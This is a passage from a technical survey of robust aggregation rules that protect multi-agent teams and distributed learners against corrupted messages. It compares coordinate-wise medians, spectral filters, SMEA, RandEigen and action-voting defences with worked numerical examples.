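so the penalty for using a coordinate-wise rule is at most √r, not √d. The effective rank lies between 1 and d. *Estimation of the covariance structure of heavy-tailed distributions* (2017) notes that it never exceeds the number of directions with any variance at all, and can be far smaller when most of them have very little. For example, messages with variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the other 63 have an effective rank of only 1.63. The quantity is standard in this field, and a robust mean estimation theorem in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) uses it too.

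Suppose the honest messages still have 64 numbers but vary in only three directions, by the same amount in each. The comparison with the running example depends on what else is held fixed, so the table gives two versions. The honest messages are normally distributed, and the adversary sends a very large number in every coordinate.

| | 64 directions | 3 directions, same largest variance | 3 directions, same total variance |
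|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 64 | 3 | 64 |
| Largest directional variance | 1 | 1 | 21.3 |
| Effective rank | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Shift of the median | 1.41 | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| Shift of the trimmed mean | 1.80 | 0.39 | 1.80 |
| Trimmed mean's shift, in standard deviations along the widest direction | 1.80 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The total shift is 0.31 whether the messages vary in three coordinates while the other 61 stay constant, or along three directions that each mix all 64 coordinates. The attack shifts the median by 0.176 standard deviations in each coordinate, so the squared shifts add up to 0.176² times the total variance, however that variance is spread over the coordinates.

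Longer messages are therefore not necessarily more vulnerable. If a designer widens the messages from 64 to 1,024 numbers without changing the total variance, this attack shifts the median and the trimmed mean no farther than before. The vulnerability increases if the extra coordinates add to the total variance.

The last two columns of the table show that a low effective rank doesn't guarantee a small error either. With the same total variance, the shift is as large as it was with 64 directions. It is smaller only relative to the spread of the honest messages, which is wider along the three directions.

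### Which measure suits a receiver

Total variance is a natural choice for training a model on many machines. Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule reaches a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most 4κG², plus a term that vanishes with more steps. G² is an upper bound on the total variance of the honest workers' gradients. No algorithm can guarantee a bound of lower order than (f/n)G², and the trimmed mean achieves this order as long as f stays clearly below n/2. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) still uses the total-variance version as its definition of a robust rule.

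An agent that receives a message feeds the vector to a network that picks an action, rather than taking a small step in the vector's direction and correcting itself in later rounds. The units in the network's first layer compute weighted sums of the coordinates.

The two measures give very different results for the attack on the median in the running example. The shift of 1.41 is only 19% of the 7.4 that separates a typical honest message from the honest average. But if a unit gives all 64 coordinates weights of equal size, an adversary who matches the signs of those weights can shift its weighted sum by the full 1.41. Over many sets of honest messages, the unit's weighted sum of the honest average has a standard deviation of only 1/√7 = 0.38, so the attack shifts the sum by 3.7 standard deviations, which could easily change the agent's action.

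Equal weights are the worst case, but random weights whose squares also add up to 1 typically give about 1.13, so even a unit with no special structure is typically exposed to most of the attack.

The adversary can't do this to every unit at once, though. The shift is a single vector with a squared length of about 2, so its squared effects along any 64 perpendicular directions add up to about 2. If the adversary knows nothing about the receiver's network, most of the shift will on average fall along directions that don't matter, and its typical effect along any one direction will be about 0.18.

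A policy that responds to only three directions of the message can be as safe as one whose messages vary in only three, but only if the adversary doesn't know which directions the policy uses. The median combines all 64 coordinates before the policy discards any directions, so an informed adversary can aim the shift at those three. If the weights of those directions are spread over many coordinates, the effect is at least about 1.1. When the honest messages vary in only three directions, with variance 1 in each, the entire shift is 0.31.

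Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a manipulative agent by trial and error against the team it was exploiting, and such an adversary could plausibly find the sensitive directions on its own. For a receiver facing one, the largest directional variance seems the safer measure, and the √r penalty applies. The penalty matters much less against a poorly informed adversary, or for a policy that depends on only a few individual coordinates.

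### The median mechanism

The same disagreement about √d has come up in economics, where one version of the belief turned out to be wrong. In the facility location problem, n people report where they live, and a planner chooses a site for a facility such as a library, trying to keep the sum of their distances to it small. People may lie to bring the library closer. The coordinate-wise median is popular because no one can gain by misreporting their location.

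The total distance to the coordinate-wise median can be longer than the total distance to the best possible site, and the ratio between them measures how much longer. In two dimensions, *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) shows that this ratio is at most √2 × √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) for an odd number of people n, which is 1.25 for seven people and approaches 1.41 for large groups. For d dimensions, the best known upper limit was √d. This limit is easy to prove because the coordinate-wise median minimizes the total distance measured as the sum of coordinate differences, which can be up to √d times the Euclidean distance. Many researchers assumed that examples this bad existed and that nobody had found them yet.

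Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, proved that the ratio is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, in any number of dimensions. They also constructed examples in which the ratio approaches 1.55 as the dimension grows, so this bound can't be improved much. For other common ways of measuring distance, the ratio is at most 3.

Their worst case shows how this fits with an error that grows as √d. About 42% of the people are at the point (1, 1, …, 1). Each of the others has the value 3.15 in about 13% of the coordinates, different ones for different people, and 0 in the rest. Half the values in every coordinate are 0, so the median can be 0 in every coordinate. The best site is (1, 1, …, 1), so with 64 coordinates the median is √64 = 8 away from it. The average distance from a person is about 5.6 to the best site and 8.7 to the median, a ratio of about 1.55.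 With four times as many coordinates, all three distances double and the ratio stays the same.

The 1.55 limit is dimension-free in the same way as κ, because the distances it compares grow together as the dimension increases. It does not by itself protect a receiver from a compromised sender, because the total distance includes the distance to the corrupted message. If that message is a million units away, an extra 55% allows an enormous error on the honest ones. The median's protection against such a message comes from its (f, κ)-robustness, which limits the squared error to κ times the total variance of the honest messages alone.

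## The view that spectral estimators remove the dimension factor

A coordinate-wise rule uses only the values along the axes, so an attack spread thinly over many coordinates can shift its estimate a long way relative to the largest directional variance. Spectral estimators instead look for the direction in which the messages vary most. They are named after the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is its set of eigenvalues. Supporters of these estimators argue that they remove the dimension factor from the error.

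The Tukey median removed the dimension factor before spectral estimators did, but it takes too long to compute in high dimensions. A version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe takes the median of the data along each of a fine mesh of directions and finds a point that agrees with all these medians. The number of directions grows exponentially with d. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists, one including Diakonikolas and Kane and the other consisting of Lai, Rao and Vempala, published the first methods whose running time grows at a practical rate. Both rely on a simple fact about variance.

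### Why a shifted average leaves a trace

Suppose a fraction ε of the vectors is corrupted, and they move the plain average a distance δ away from the honest average. The plain average is (1 − ε) times the honest average plus ε times the corrupted average, so the corrupted average must lie δ/ε from the honest average, in the direction of the shift. For a fixed δ, this distance grows as ε shrinks.

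Now take the variance of all the vectors along that direction. When data consist of two groups, the variance is the average variance within the groups plus a term for the gap between them, which is ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap. The gap here is δ/ε, so

variance ≥ (1 − ε) × (honest variance) + (1 − ε) × δ²/ε

For small ε the added term is about δ²/ε, the figure that Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, use to explain why filtering works. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the variance in the widest direction, so it must be at least as large as the right-hand side. Conversely, if the largest eigenvalue is at most λ, then

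δ ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε))

and the dimension does not appear.

In the running example ε is 1/8, so a shift of δ adds 7δ² to the variance along the direction of the shift. If the honest average is at 0, a message with 1 in every coordinate shifts the plain average by a distance of 1. This adds 7/64, or about 0.11, to the variance of each coordinate, which is too little to notice. Along the diagonal direction, which weights all 64 coordinates equally, it adds 7 to the honest distribution's variance of 1.

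Standard algorithms find the direction of largest variance in about d³ steps, so the receiver also doesn't have to guess which of the 2⁶⁴ sign patterns the adversary has chosen.

### The filter, step by step

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues repeats the following steps:

1. Average the messages that remain.
2. Compute their covariance matrix around that average.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector v, the direction in which the messages vary most.
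4. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, return the average and stop.
5. Otherwise, project the messages onto v, which gives a single number for each, and measure how far each number is from the average.
6. Remove the messages beyond some cut-off and go back to step 1.

The cut-off has to remove more corrupted messages than honest ones. If the honest messages have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the filter uses a distance beyond which there are more messages than such tails would produce. For example, only about 0.3% of normal values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so if 5% of the messages lie that far out along v, most of those must be corrupted. If the receiver knows only an upper bound on the honest messages' variance, the filter sets the cut-off to a random fraction of the largest distance, with larger fractions more likely. This can remove honest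 messages, but Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that with high probability the total number removed stays within a constant multiple of εn.

Other versions change only the removal step. The randomized filter that Lee and colleagues start from removes each message with probability equal to its distance along v divided by the largest such distance, so it always removes the farthest message. A version in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma* by Allouah and colleagues gives each message a weight and gradually reduces the weights of the distant ones.

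The filter has to recompute v in every round because corrupted messages may pull in several perpendicular directions, and only one of these can be the widest. Removing the messages that stand out in one direction can reveal others that stand out in a different direction.

### What the filter guarantees

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove two results about the mean, each holding with probability at least 90%. The table omits constants, as well as some logarithmic factors in the first row.

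| What the receiver knows about honest messages | Messages needed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than normal, variance exactly 1 in every direction | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Largest directional variance at most σ² | (d/ε) × log d | σ√ε |

The errors differ because an adversary who shifts the mean by δ adds about δ²/ε to the variance. If the receiver knows that the honest variance is exactly 1, it can keep filtering until the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 by only about ε log(1/ε). Setting δ²/ε equal to that excess gives δ = ε√log(1/ε). If the receiver knows only that the honest variance is at most σ², it needs a higher threshold, which Diakonikolas and colleagues set at 9σ². An adversary can then hide a shift of up to 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is 1.13σ when one message in eight is bad, not counting any error from removing honest messages.

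Neither error depends on d, but the number of messages needed does. With d = 64 and ε = 1/8, d/ε² is 4,096 and (d/ε) × log d is about 2,100. A team of eight provides far fewer messages than either.

The filter needs this many messages because it compares variances, and the variance of a small sample is an unreliable estimate of the distribution's variance. In the running example, each honest message also lies about 8 from the mean, so it adds about 7 to the variance along its own direction. The largest directional variance of seven honest messages is typically about 14, although the distribution has a variance of 1 in every direction. A filter with a threshold of 9 would therefore remove honest messages even if nobody had tampered with any.

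Zhu and colleagues deal with a shortage of senders by raising the threshold. Their filter stops once the largest eigenvalue falls below

2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² × (1 + d·log(d/p)/(nε)) × σ²

where p is the accepted probability of failure. For eight messages of 64 numbers and p = 10%, this is about 1,290σ². A corrupted message could then move the average by as much as 13.6σ without being removed, whereas the large-number attack shifts the median by 1.41 and the trimmed mean by 1.80.

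The receiver can do much better if it knows roughly how widely a small set of honest messages scatters. In the version of spectral filtering that Allouah and colleagues analyze, the receiver must supply an upper limit σ₀² on the largest directional variance of the honest messages actually sent. The squared error is then at most about 1.17σ₀², where 1.17 is the coefficient given earlier. If the receiver has learned from clean runs that σ₀² is about 14, the error is at most about 4.0, which is still a weaker guarantee than the trimmed mean's limit of 3.0 for the same messages.

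In the published experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and had plenty of data, with 1,000 samples per coordinate (100,000 to 400,000 vectors for 100 to 400 coordinates). They also had to tune the filter, because the earlier algorithm's constants were so conservative that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They adjusted the cut-off by repeated trials until the filter removed between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the data. Measuring distances along v from the median instead of the average reduced the error further.

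One of their tests used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, which normally produce a recognizable map of Europe when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. Added noise ruined the map, and filtering mostly restored it, but the filter also removed some real people's data, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so little distinguished them from noise. A filter could similarly remove the message of a teammate who sees something that no one else sees.

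### Recursive halving and quantum entropy scoring

The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala divides up the space instead of removing suspicious messages one direction at a time. Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022) explain and develop this idea in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*.

Suppose the honest messages have variance 1 in every direction. The receiver first discards any message much farther from the center than √d. The corrupted messages that remain have lengths of about √d, so they can add at most about εd to the total variance. At most half of the d perpendicular directions can therefore gain more than 2ε each. In the other half, δ²/ε is at most about 2ε, so the shift is at most about 1.4ε, which is small enough for the receiver to keep the plain average. It then repeats the procedure on the half with the larger variances. When one direction is left, it takes the median.

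Reducing 64 directions to one takes six halvings. Each halving adds an error of order ε, and these errors are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total is of order ε√log d, which grows very slowly with the dimension. With logarithms to base 2, the factor for 64 directions is √6, or about 2.4, compared with 8 for √d.

The original method uses a separate batch of messages for each round to keep the rounds statistically independent. Eight messages would provide about one per round. The version by Bateni and colleagues reuses the same messages in every round and keeps about 37% of the directions each time instead of half. Its squared error is of order (r/n + ε² log(1/ε)) × log d, where r is the effective rank, so it needs fewer messages when they vary in only a few directions. It has the highest possible breakdown point, 1/2, and needs only an upper limit on ε. But it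 also requires at least an approximate covariance matrix of the honest messages, which a team would have to estimate from clean runs.

Quantum entropy scoring examines many directions at once. Dong, Hopkins and Li introduced it in 2019 to reduce the number of filtering rounds. A message's score is a weighted sum of its squared distances from the average along all the eigenvectors. The weight of an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ is proportional to exp(αλₖ), where the user chooses α. With α = 0, all directions count equally, so the score depends only on a message's distance from the average. With a very large α, only the direction with the largest spread counts, as in the ordinary filter.

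Intermediate values of α are more useful. Suppose two groups of corrupted messages are shifted in perpendicular directions, raising the variance to 10 along one and 9 along the other, while the remaining 62 directions have variance 1. With α = 1, the two directions get 73% and 27% of the weight, and the other 62 together get less than 1%. Both groups therefore receive high scores in the same round, whereas the ordinary filter would first address the direction with the larger variance. The method's name refers to a measure of entropy from quantum physics that leads to these exponential weights. According to Zhu and colleagues, such techniques can reduce the computation needed for filtering to about nd steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, without increasing the error.

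### Checking every subset

Allouah and colleagues propose a rule that needs no variance limit, no cut-off and no assumption about the distribution. Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA, works as follows:

1. List every subset of n − f messages.
2. Compute the largest directional variance of each subset.
3. Choose the subset for which this is smallest.
4. Return the plain average of that subset.

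One of the subsets contains only honest messages. If SMEA chooses a different one, that subset's largest variance in any direction is no greater than the honest subset's, so any corrupted messages in it can't have much influence.

The five messages from the earlier table show how this works. A, B, C and D are honest, and their average is (2.5, 4). Since f is 1, there are five subsets to compare. The table gives the largest directional variance of each subset for two choices of the corrupted message E.

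| Message left out | E = (100, −50) | E = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,326 | 1.84 |
| B | 2,310 | 3.27 |
| C | 2,330 | 3.25 |
| D | 2,354 | 3.34 |
| E | 2.55 | 2.55 |

SMEA can do worse than the median and trimmed mean when the attack is moderate. With E = (100, −50), SMEA leaves out E and returns the honest average exactly, while the median is off by 1.12 and the trimmed mean by 0.83. With E = (5, 5), SMEA leaves out the honest message A instead and returns (3.5, 4.75), an error of 1.25. The median's error is again 1.12, and the trimmed mean's is 0.60.

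### The guarantee and why it holds

Allouah and colleagues prove that SMEA satisfies the stricter definition of robustness, the one based on the largest directional variance, with

κ = 4f/(n − f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

The coefficient is 0.78 for n = 8 and f = 1, and 3 for n = 12 and f = 3. It does not depend on d, and f only has to be less than n/2.

The relation between shift and variance gives a short proof with a slightly better constant. Let S be the honest messages, S* the subset that SMEA chooses, and λ the largest directional variance of S. S and S* each have n − f messages, at most f of which are missing from the other subset.

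Start with the messages the two subsets share and add the remaining honest ones to get S. The added messages make up a fraction of at most f/(n − f), and the variance of S is at most λ in every direction. Putting that fraction in place of ε in the earlier formula shows that they move the average by at most √(λf/(n − 2f)). The same limit applies when the corrupted messages join the shared ones to form S*. The variance of S* can't exceed λ either, since otherwise SMEA would have chosen S. The averages of S and S* are therefore at most twice this distance apart, so

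squared error ≤ 4f/(n − 2f) × λ

The coefficient is now 0.67 for n = 8 and f = 1, and 2 for n = 12 and f = 3. It cannot be reduced further for SMEA. Suppose six honest messages are at 0, one is at −1, and the corrupted message is just below +1. SMEA leaves out the honest message at −1, and its squared error approaches 0.67 times the honest variance as the corrupted message approaches +1. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), so for a given honest variance, SMEA's worst error is at most twice the best possible.

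With eight messages, the trimmed mean's squared error is at most 1/6 of the total variance of the honest messages, and SMEA's is at most 2/3 of their largest directional variance. SMEA therefore has the better guarantee only if the total variance is more than four times the largest directional variance. This ratio can't exceed six, however long the messages are, because the seven honest messages vary in at most six directions around their average. Even at six, SMEA's limit on the error is only about 18% lower than the trimmed mean's. If the honest messages vary mostly in one direction, the trimmed mean's limit is about half of SMEA's.

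In the running example, the total variance is 54.9 and the largest directional variance is about 14, a ratio of 3.9. SMEA's error is at most about 3.1 and the trimmed mean's is at most 3.0, so SMEA gains no advantage from avoiding the dimension factor. The dimension still matters because the largest directional variance of seven messages grows with their dimension, even when the distribution's variance in each direction stays at 1. These are worst-case limits, so typical errors may compare differently.

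SMEA leaves out f messages even when every message is honest. In the running example with eight honest messages, this moves the average by about 1.1.

The rule is still a standard reference. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, use it as their example of a rule whose coefficient is of the optimal order, f/n. They also mention a faster variant, a filter called CAF, which doesn't require a known bound on the honest variance.

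### What SMEA costs a small team

Each subset leaves out f of the n messages, so there are 8 subsets for n = 8 and f = 1, and (12 × 11 × 10)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 220 for n = 12 and f = 3. If f stays a fixed share of the team, the number of subsets grows exponentially with f, which Allouah and colleagues regard as the main drawback of the method. They had in mind training large models across many machines, where the number quickly becomes unmanageable.

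They estimate the cost as the number of subsets times d³, because finding the largest eigenvalue of a d-by-d matrix takes about d³ steps. When there are fewer messages than coordinates, a smaller matrix gives the same answer. Subtract a subset's average from each of its m messages and write the results as the rows of a matrix Y, with m rows and d columns. The covariance matrix is YᵀY/m, which is d by d. The matrix YYᵀ/m is only m by m, and its entries are the inner products of the rows, divided by m. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.)

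YᵀY and YYᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If YᵀYv = λv, then multiplying both sides by Y gives YYᵀ(Yv) = λ(Yv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of YYᵀ. The same argument works in reverse. For seven messages of 64 numbers, the receiver can therefore work with a 7-by-7 matrix instead of a 64-by-64 one.

The receiver also needs to compute the inner products only once. Eight messages have 36 inner products, including each message with itself, and computing them takes 36 × 64 = 2,304 multiplications. For each subset, the receiver picks out the entries for its messages, subtracts the average of each row and each column, and adds back the overall average. This has the same effect as centering the messages. The following table gives approximate operation counts for d = 64, counting m³ steps for the eigenvalues of an m-by-m matrix.

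| n | f | Subsets | Steps with covariance matrices | Steps with inner products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 2.1 million | 5,000 |
| 12 | 3 | 220 | 58 million | 165,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 4.1 billion | 52 million |
| 30 | 10 | 30 million | 7.9 trillion | 240 billion |

At a billion steps per second, a receiver would need about 0.2 milliseconds to run SMEA on twelve messages, which is fast enough to do every time the agents communicate. With thirty messages and ten possible adversaries, it would need about four minutes, so SMEA is practical only for small teams.

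Longer messages add little computation, because d affects only the inner products. For a team of eight, increasing the message length from 64 to 1,024 numbers raises the number of steps from about 5,000 to about 40,000. Rotating the axes doesn't change the inner products, so SMEA is rotation-equivariant, unlike the coordinate-wise rules.

### Very long vectors

Computation is a much bigger problem in machine learning, where the vectors are often updates to a network with millions of parameters. A covariance matrix for a million numbers has a trillion entries, so practical versions of the filter split each vector into blocks, often of 1,000 coordinates each, and filter each block separately.

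Splitting the coordinates into blocks brings back the dimension factor. An adversary can cause an error of order σ√ε in every block at once, and with d/C blocks of C coordinates, the errors combine by Pythagoras' theorem to about σ√(εd/C). Choudhary and colleagues confirmed this in theory and in experiments. A coordinate-wise rule is the extreme case, with one coordinate per block. Larger blocks reduce the error but take longer. Lee and colleagues measured about 35 seconds per training step with blocks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000.

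Their own method, RandEigen, is a filter that avoids blocks. It multiplies each vector by a random matrix to get a vector with far fewer coordinates, which roughly preserves the distances between vectors. It then finds the widest direction of the shortened vectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the covariance matrix until it converges to that direction. The filter uses the shortened vectors to decide which messages to remove, then averages the remaining messages in their original form. This takes about nd steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

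RandEigen also doesn't need a limit on the variance of the honest messages. It stops when the largest eigenvalue barely changes from one round to the next, when it has run for 2εn rounds, or when fewer than (1 − 5ε)n messages remain.

In tests with 100 senders, 20 of them malicious, and vectors of about 262,000 numbers, RandEigen took about 2.4 seconds per step, compared with 30 to 40 seconds for filtering in blocks. Under an attack designed to defeat block filtering, a digit-recognition model reached 93.4% accuracy when trained with RandEigen but 9.8%, no better than guessing, when trained with block filtering. Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first method to combine this speed with an error bound that doesn't depend on d. Zhu and colleagues had already credited earlier algorithms with a similar combination, so RandEigen's more distinctive advance may be that it needs no variance limit.

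The theory behind RandEigen is of little use to a small team. It requires ε, the fraction of bad messages, to be at most 1/12, so it does not cover one bad message in eight, although the method worked in experiments with much higher fractions. At ε = 1/12, the bound on the error is √20 × (2/ε + 2), or about 116, times the square root of the largest directional variance, whereas the √d factor that it replaces is only 8 for messages of 64 numbers.

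The random shortening wouldn't help either. With the settings that Lee and colleagues use, it produces vectors with 100 × log d coordinates. For d = 64 that is about 416, more than six times the original length. The method only shortens vectors that have more than about 650 coordinates.

Messages of tens or hundreds of numbers don't need any of these measures. A 64-by-64 covariance matrix has 4,096 entries, and an ordinary processor finds its largest eigenvalue in a fraction of a second. If the messages were much longer, a small team could still use inner products, without blocks or random projections. Eight messages of a million numbers each would require 36 million multiplications and an 8-by-8 matrix. Computation is a serious obstacle only when the vectors are both long and numerous, whereas a small team's difficulty is having too few messages to estimate the variance well.

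## The view that a team should aggregate fewer numbers

Coordinate-wise and spectral rules both estimate the average honest message. The receiver usually needs that average only to choose an action, which may be two or three numbers or one option out of ten. Some researchers therefore reduce each vector to something short before aggregating.

Aggregating fewer numbers could help a receiver whose policy depends on only three perpendicular directions of a message. In the running example, the receiver can compute each message's components along those directions and then take the median of each component. The large-number attack then shifts the result by 0.176 × √3 ≈ 0.31, whereas an informed adversary can shift it by 1.1 or more if the receiver takes the median before computing the components.

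### Projecting parameter vectors onto shared features

Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, reduce each vector to a single number. Their agents exchange vectors during training, and the vectors contain model parameters, not observations. Each agent receives a private reward and tries to learn the team's average reward (and, in the same way, its expected future reward). It predicts the reward as f·λ, where f is a list of features of the current situation, identical for all agents, and λ is the agent's own list of parameters. After each step the agent compares the prediction with its reward, moves its parameters along f in proportion to the error e, and sends the result:

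λ̃ = λ + α × e × f

Here α is the step size. The receiver i knows f and α, so it can estimate sender j's error from the vector that j sent:

e_j ≈ f·(λ̃_j − λ_i) / (α‖f‖²)

The estimate is exact if the two agents had the same parameters before the step. The receiver sorts these scalars and drops up to H of the highest and up to H of the lowest, but never its own, where H is the number of compromised agents it is meant to tolerate. It then averages the rest and moves its parameters along f by that average. A compromised agent can send any vector, but only the component along f has any effect.

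Figura and colleagues object to element-wise trimming because a model's predictions depend on its parameters in combination. In their example, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another, so the averages are 2 and −2. The model has two parameters. Its prediction is the first parameter in the first state and the sum of both in the second, so the correct parameters are (2, −4). A compromised agent always sends (5, −10).

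Trimming removes the 5 and the −10 but also an honest value from the opposite end of each column, which pushes the first parameter up and the second down. The two errors partly cancel in the second state, where the model adds the parameters, so the agents' learning there does little to correct them. If both states are equally common and the steps are small, the parameters settle at about (3.5, −6). The team then expects a reward of 3.5 in a state where no honest agent ever gets more than 3. Dropping the highest and lowest projected errors instead gives predictions of about 2.5 and −2.5, which are within the honest range in both states. The error from trimming each coordinate has little to do with √d here, since these vectors have only two coordinates.

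The theory requires a network in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member who hears from 2H + 1 or more agents outside that group. If everyone hears everyone, five agents are enough for H = 1, and the requirement doesn't grow with d, unlike the number of teammates a convex-hull guarantee needs. The honest agents' parameters then end up within a bounded distance of the values they should have. This distance depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ, and it shrinks to zero if they all receive the same reward. Coordinate-wise trimming also makes no error once the honest vectors are identical, so that last result doesn't favor projection.

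The method is harder to apply to neural networks, because their features differ from agent to agent. Figura and colleagues project only the output layer and use element-wise trimming for the hidden layers. In their test networks, which have two hidden layers of 30 units, the second hidden layer has about 900 weights and the output layer about 30. Five agents had to reach target positions on a 6 × 6 grid without colliding. One of them was greedy, faulty or deliberately hostile, depending on the scenario. With no trimming (H = 0), the greedy agent got the others to serve its own objective. With H = 1, the team learned near-optimal behavior in every scenario. The test didn't include element-wise trimming of the whole network, so we can't tell how much the projection contributed.

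A later comparison is less encouraging. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents to form a circle while an attacker altered messages on one or two communication links. With either projection or element-wise trimming, the team ended with lower rewards than it did without an attack. Lee and Panagou's own method matched the attack-free team. Its agents relay the vectors they receive, and in this test a receiver accepted a vector only if more identical copies arrived than the attacker could forge. Comparing copies works equally well for vectors of any length. But the method assumes that every agent is honest and only the links are corrupt, so a compromised teammate who sends the same false vector to everyone would pass the check.

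Projection also doesn't carry over easily from parameters to learned messages. Every honest agent moves its parameters along a direction the receiver already knows, so the rest of the vector contains no new information. The receiver doesn't know a learned message's direction in advance, because it depends on what only the sender has seen. In the running example, keeping one direction out of 64 would discard 63/64 of the variance. The receiver's own policy, however, does reduce a long vector to a few numbers.

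### Voting over actions

Sun and colleagues use the policy this way in their ablated message ensemble (AME), where "ablated" means that some messages are left out. During training, an agent acts on its own observations and a random subset of k messages. When deployed, it runs the same policy on every subset of size k and gets one proposed action from each. It then takes the most common proposal if the actions are discrete, or the coordinate-wise median of the proposals if they are continuous.

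For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must contain only honest messages. This table shows how many do when eight messages arrive.

| Subset size k | All subsets | Honest only, f = 1 | Honest only, f = 2 | Honest only, f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

With one adversary the largest permitted k is 3, since at k = 4 exactly half of the subsets are honest. With two adversaries it is 2, and with three it is 1. A permitted k always exists if fewer than half of the messages are bad, regardless of message length.

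Sun and colleagues prove that each coordinate of the chosen action then lies between the lowest and highest values that honest subsets produce. In their driving example, if honest subsets produce speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 should be safe too. But a value between two safe ones isn't always safe. If half of the honest subsets lead to swerving left around an obstacle and half lead to swerving right, the median could be to drive straight into it.

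For discrete actions, the winning action needs more votes than there are subsets containing a bad message. With f = 1 and k = 2, seven subsets contain the bad message, so eight votes out of 28 are enough. At least one honest subset must then have proposed the winner, though the other seven votes may all come from the adversary. If the condition holds at every step, the total reward is no lower than the worst the policy could get from random subsets of honest messages. For continuous actions, this guaranteed minimum is reduced by an amount that depends on how differently the environment responds to actions within the honest range.

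Larger subsets give the policy more information but also let the adversary affect a larger share of the proposals. One bad message in eight affects an eighth of the proposals at k = 1, a quarter at k = 2 and three eighths at k = 3. If all the affected proposals are extreme, the median moves to about the 28th of the 35 honest proposals at k = 3, compared with between the fourth and fifth of the seven honest proposals at k = 1.

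If the condition on k makes most subsets exclude the adversary, most subsets also exclude any particular honest teammate. This seems more serious for small teams. In the secret-sharing task from Vijay and colleagues, each agent receives four messages, and guarding against one adversary requires k = 1. If only one teammate knows the secret, its message determines one of the four proposals.

Computation is a smaller problem. Sun and colleagues used policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. In one of their tasks, evaluating the policy 28 times takes about 330,000 multiplications. That is well above the roughly 5,000 steps that SMEA needs for eight messages, but still takes less than a millisecond at a billion steps per second. Computation time would matter more for a large policy or team. For example, with 29 messages and three adversaries, the largest permitted k is 5, which gives 118,755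 subsets.

The receiver can save time by evaluating a random sample of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. For eight messages with f = 1 and k = 2, five random subsets have an honest majority about 92% of the time. If the receiver draws a new sample at each step, the chance of an honest majority at all 50 steps of an episode is about 1%. The agent may still act sensibly without an honest majority, and in the experiments AME beat undefended agents even with a single random subset.

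Those experiments are unusually close to the running example. In one, nine agents searched for food, and each received eight messages of eight numbers. In another, ten agents managed inventories of three products. With k = 2, agents using AME earned about as much with one or two adversaries as with none. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that couldn't communicate.

The messages in both tasks followed fixed formats, but a third task used learned messages of 32 numbers. Nine agents each saw small patches of a handwritten digit and had to identify it together. The original system averaged the incoming messages, and trained attackers greatly reduced its precision, while AME held up well. Sun and colleagues compared AME with undefended agents and with agents trained against simulated attackers, but not with a median or a spectral filter applied to the messages. That comparison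 would have more directly tested the case for aggregating actions.

AME can also help find compromised senders. The receiver sets k = 1, computes the action that each message would lead to, and measures how far each action is from the median action. In a test with two compromised teammates and six honest ones, the compromised ones had noticeably larger distances. Comparing short action vectors avoids estimating how the messages vary in 64 dimensions, but Sun and colleagues don't guarantee that this method finds the right sender.

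### Weighting action preferences

AME treats every message alike, even when the receiver has evidence that one is false. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, give the example of a message whose coordinates place a target where the receiver has already searched. Their system, ADMAC, uses such evidence to weight each message.

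An ADMAC agent first scores each possible action based on its own observations. It then turns each message into another list of scores, one per action, and multiplies that list by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. It adds up all the lists and converts the totals into probabilities. With ten actions, a message of 64 numbers affects the decision only through ten scores and a weight.

Suppose there are three actions and the agent has no preference of its own. Two honest messages each give the scores (1, 0, 0), and a corrupted one gives (0, 0, 5). If all three messages have weight 1, the totals are (2, 0, 5), and the agent picks the third action about 95% of the time. If the corrupted message has weight 0.1 instead, the totals are (2, 0, 0.5), and the agent picks the first action about 74% of the time and the third about 16%.

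A separate network estimates the weights from the agent's observation, its memory and the message. Yu and colleagues first train the team without attacks, then collect about 300,000 examples, some with random or adversarial changes to the messages. They label a message reliable if it gives an above-average score to the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. A corrupted message can therefore count as reliable if it supports that action, and a genuine one can count as unreliable.

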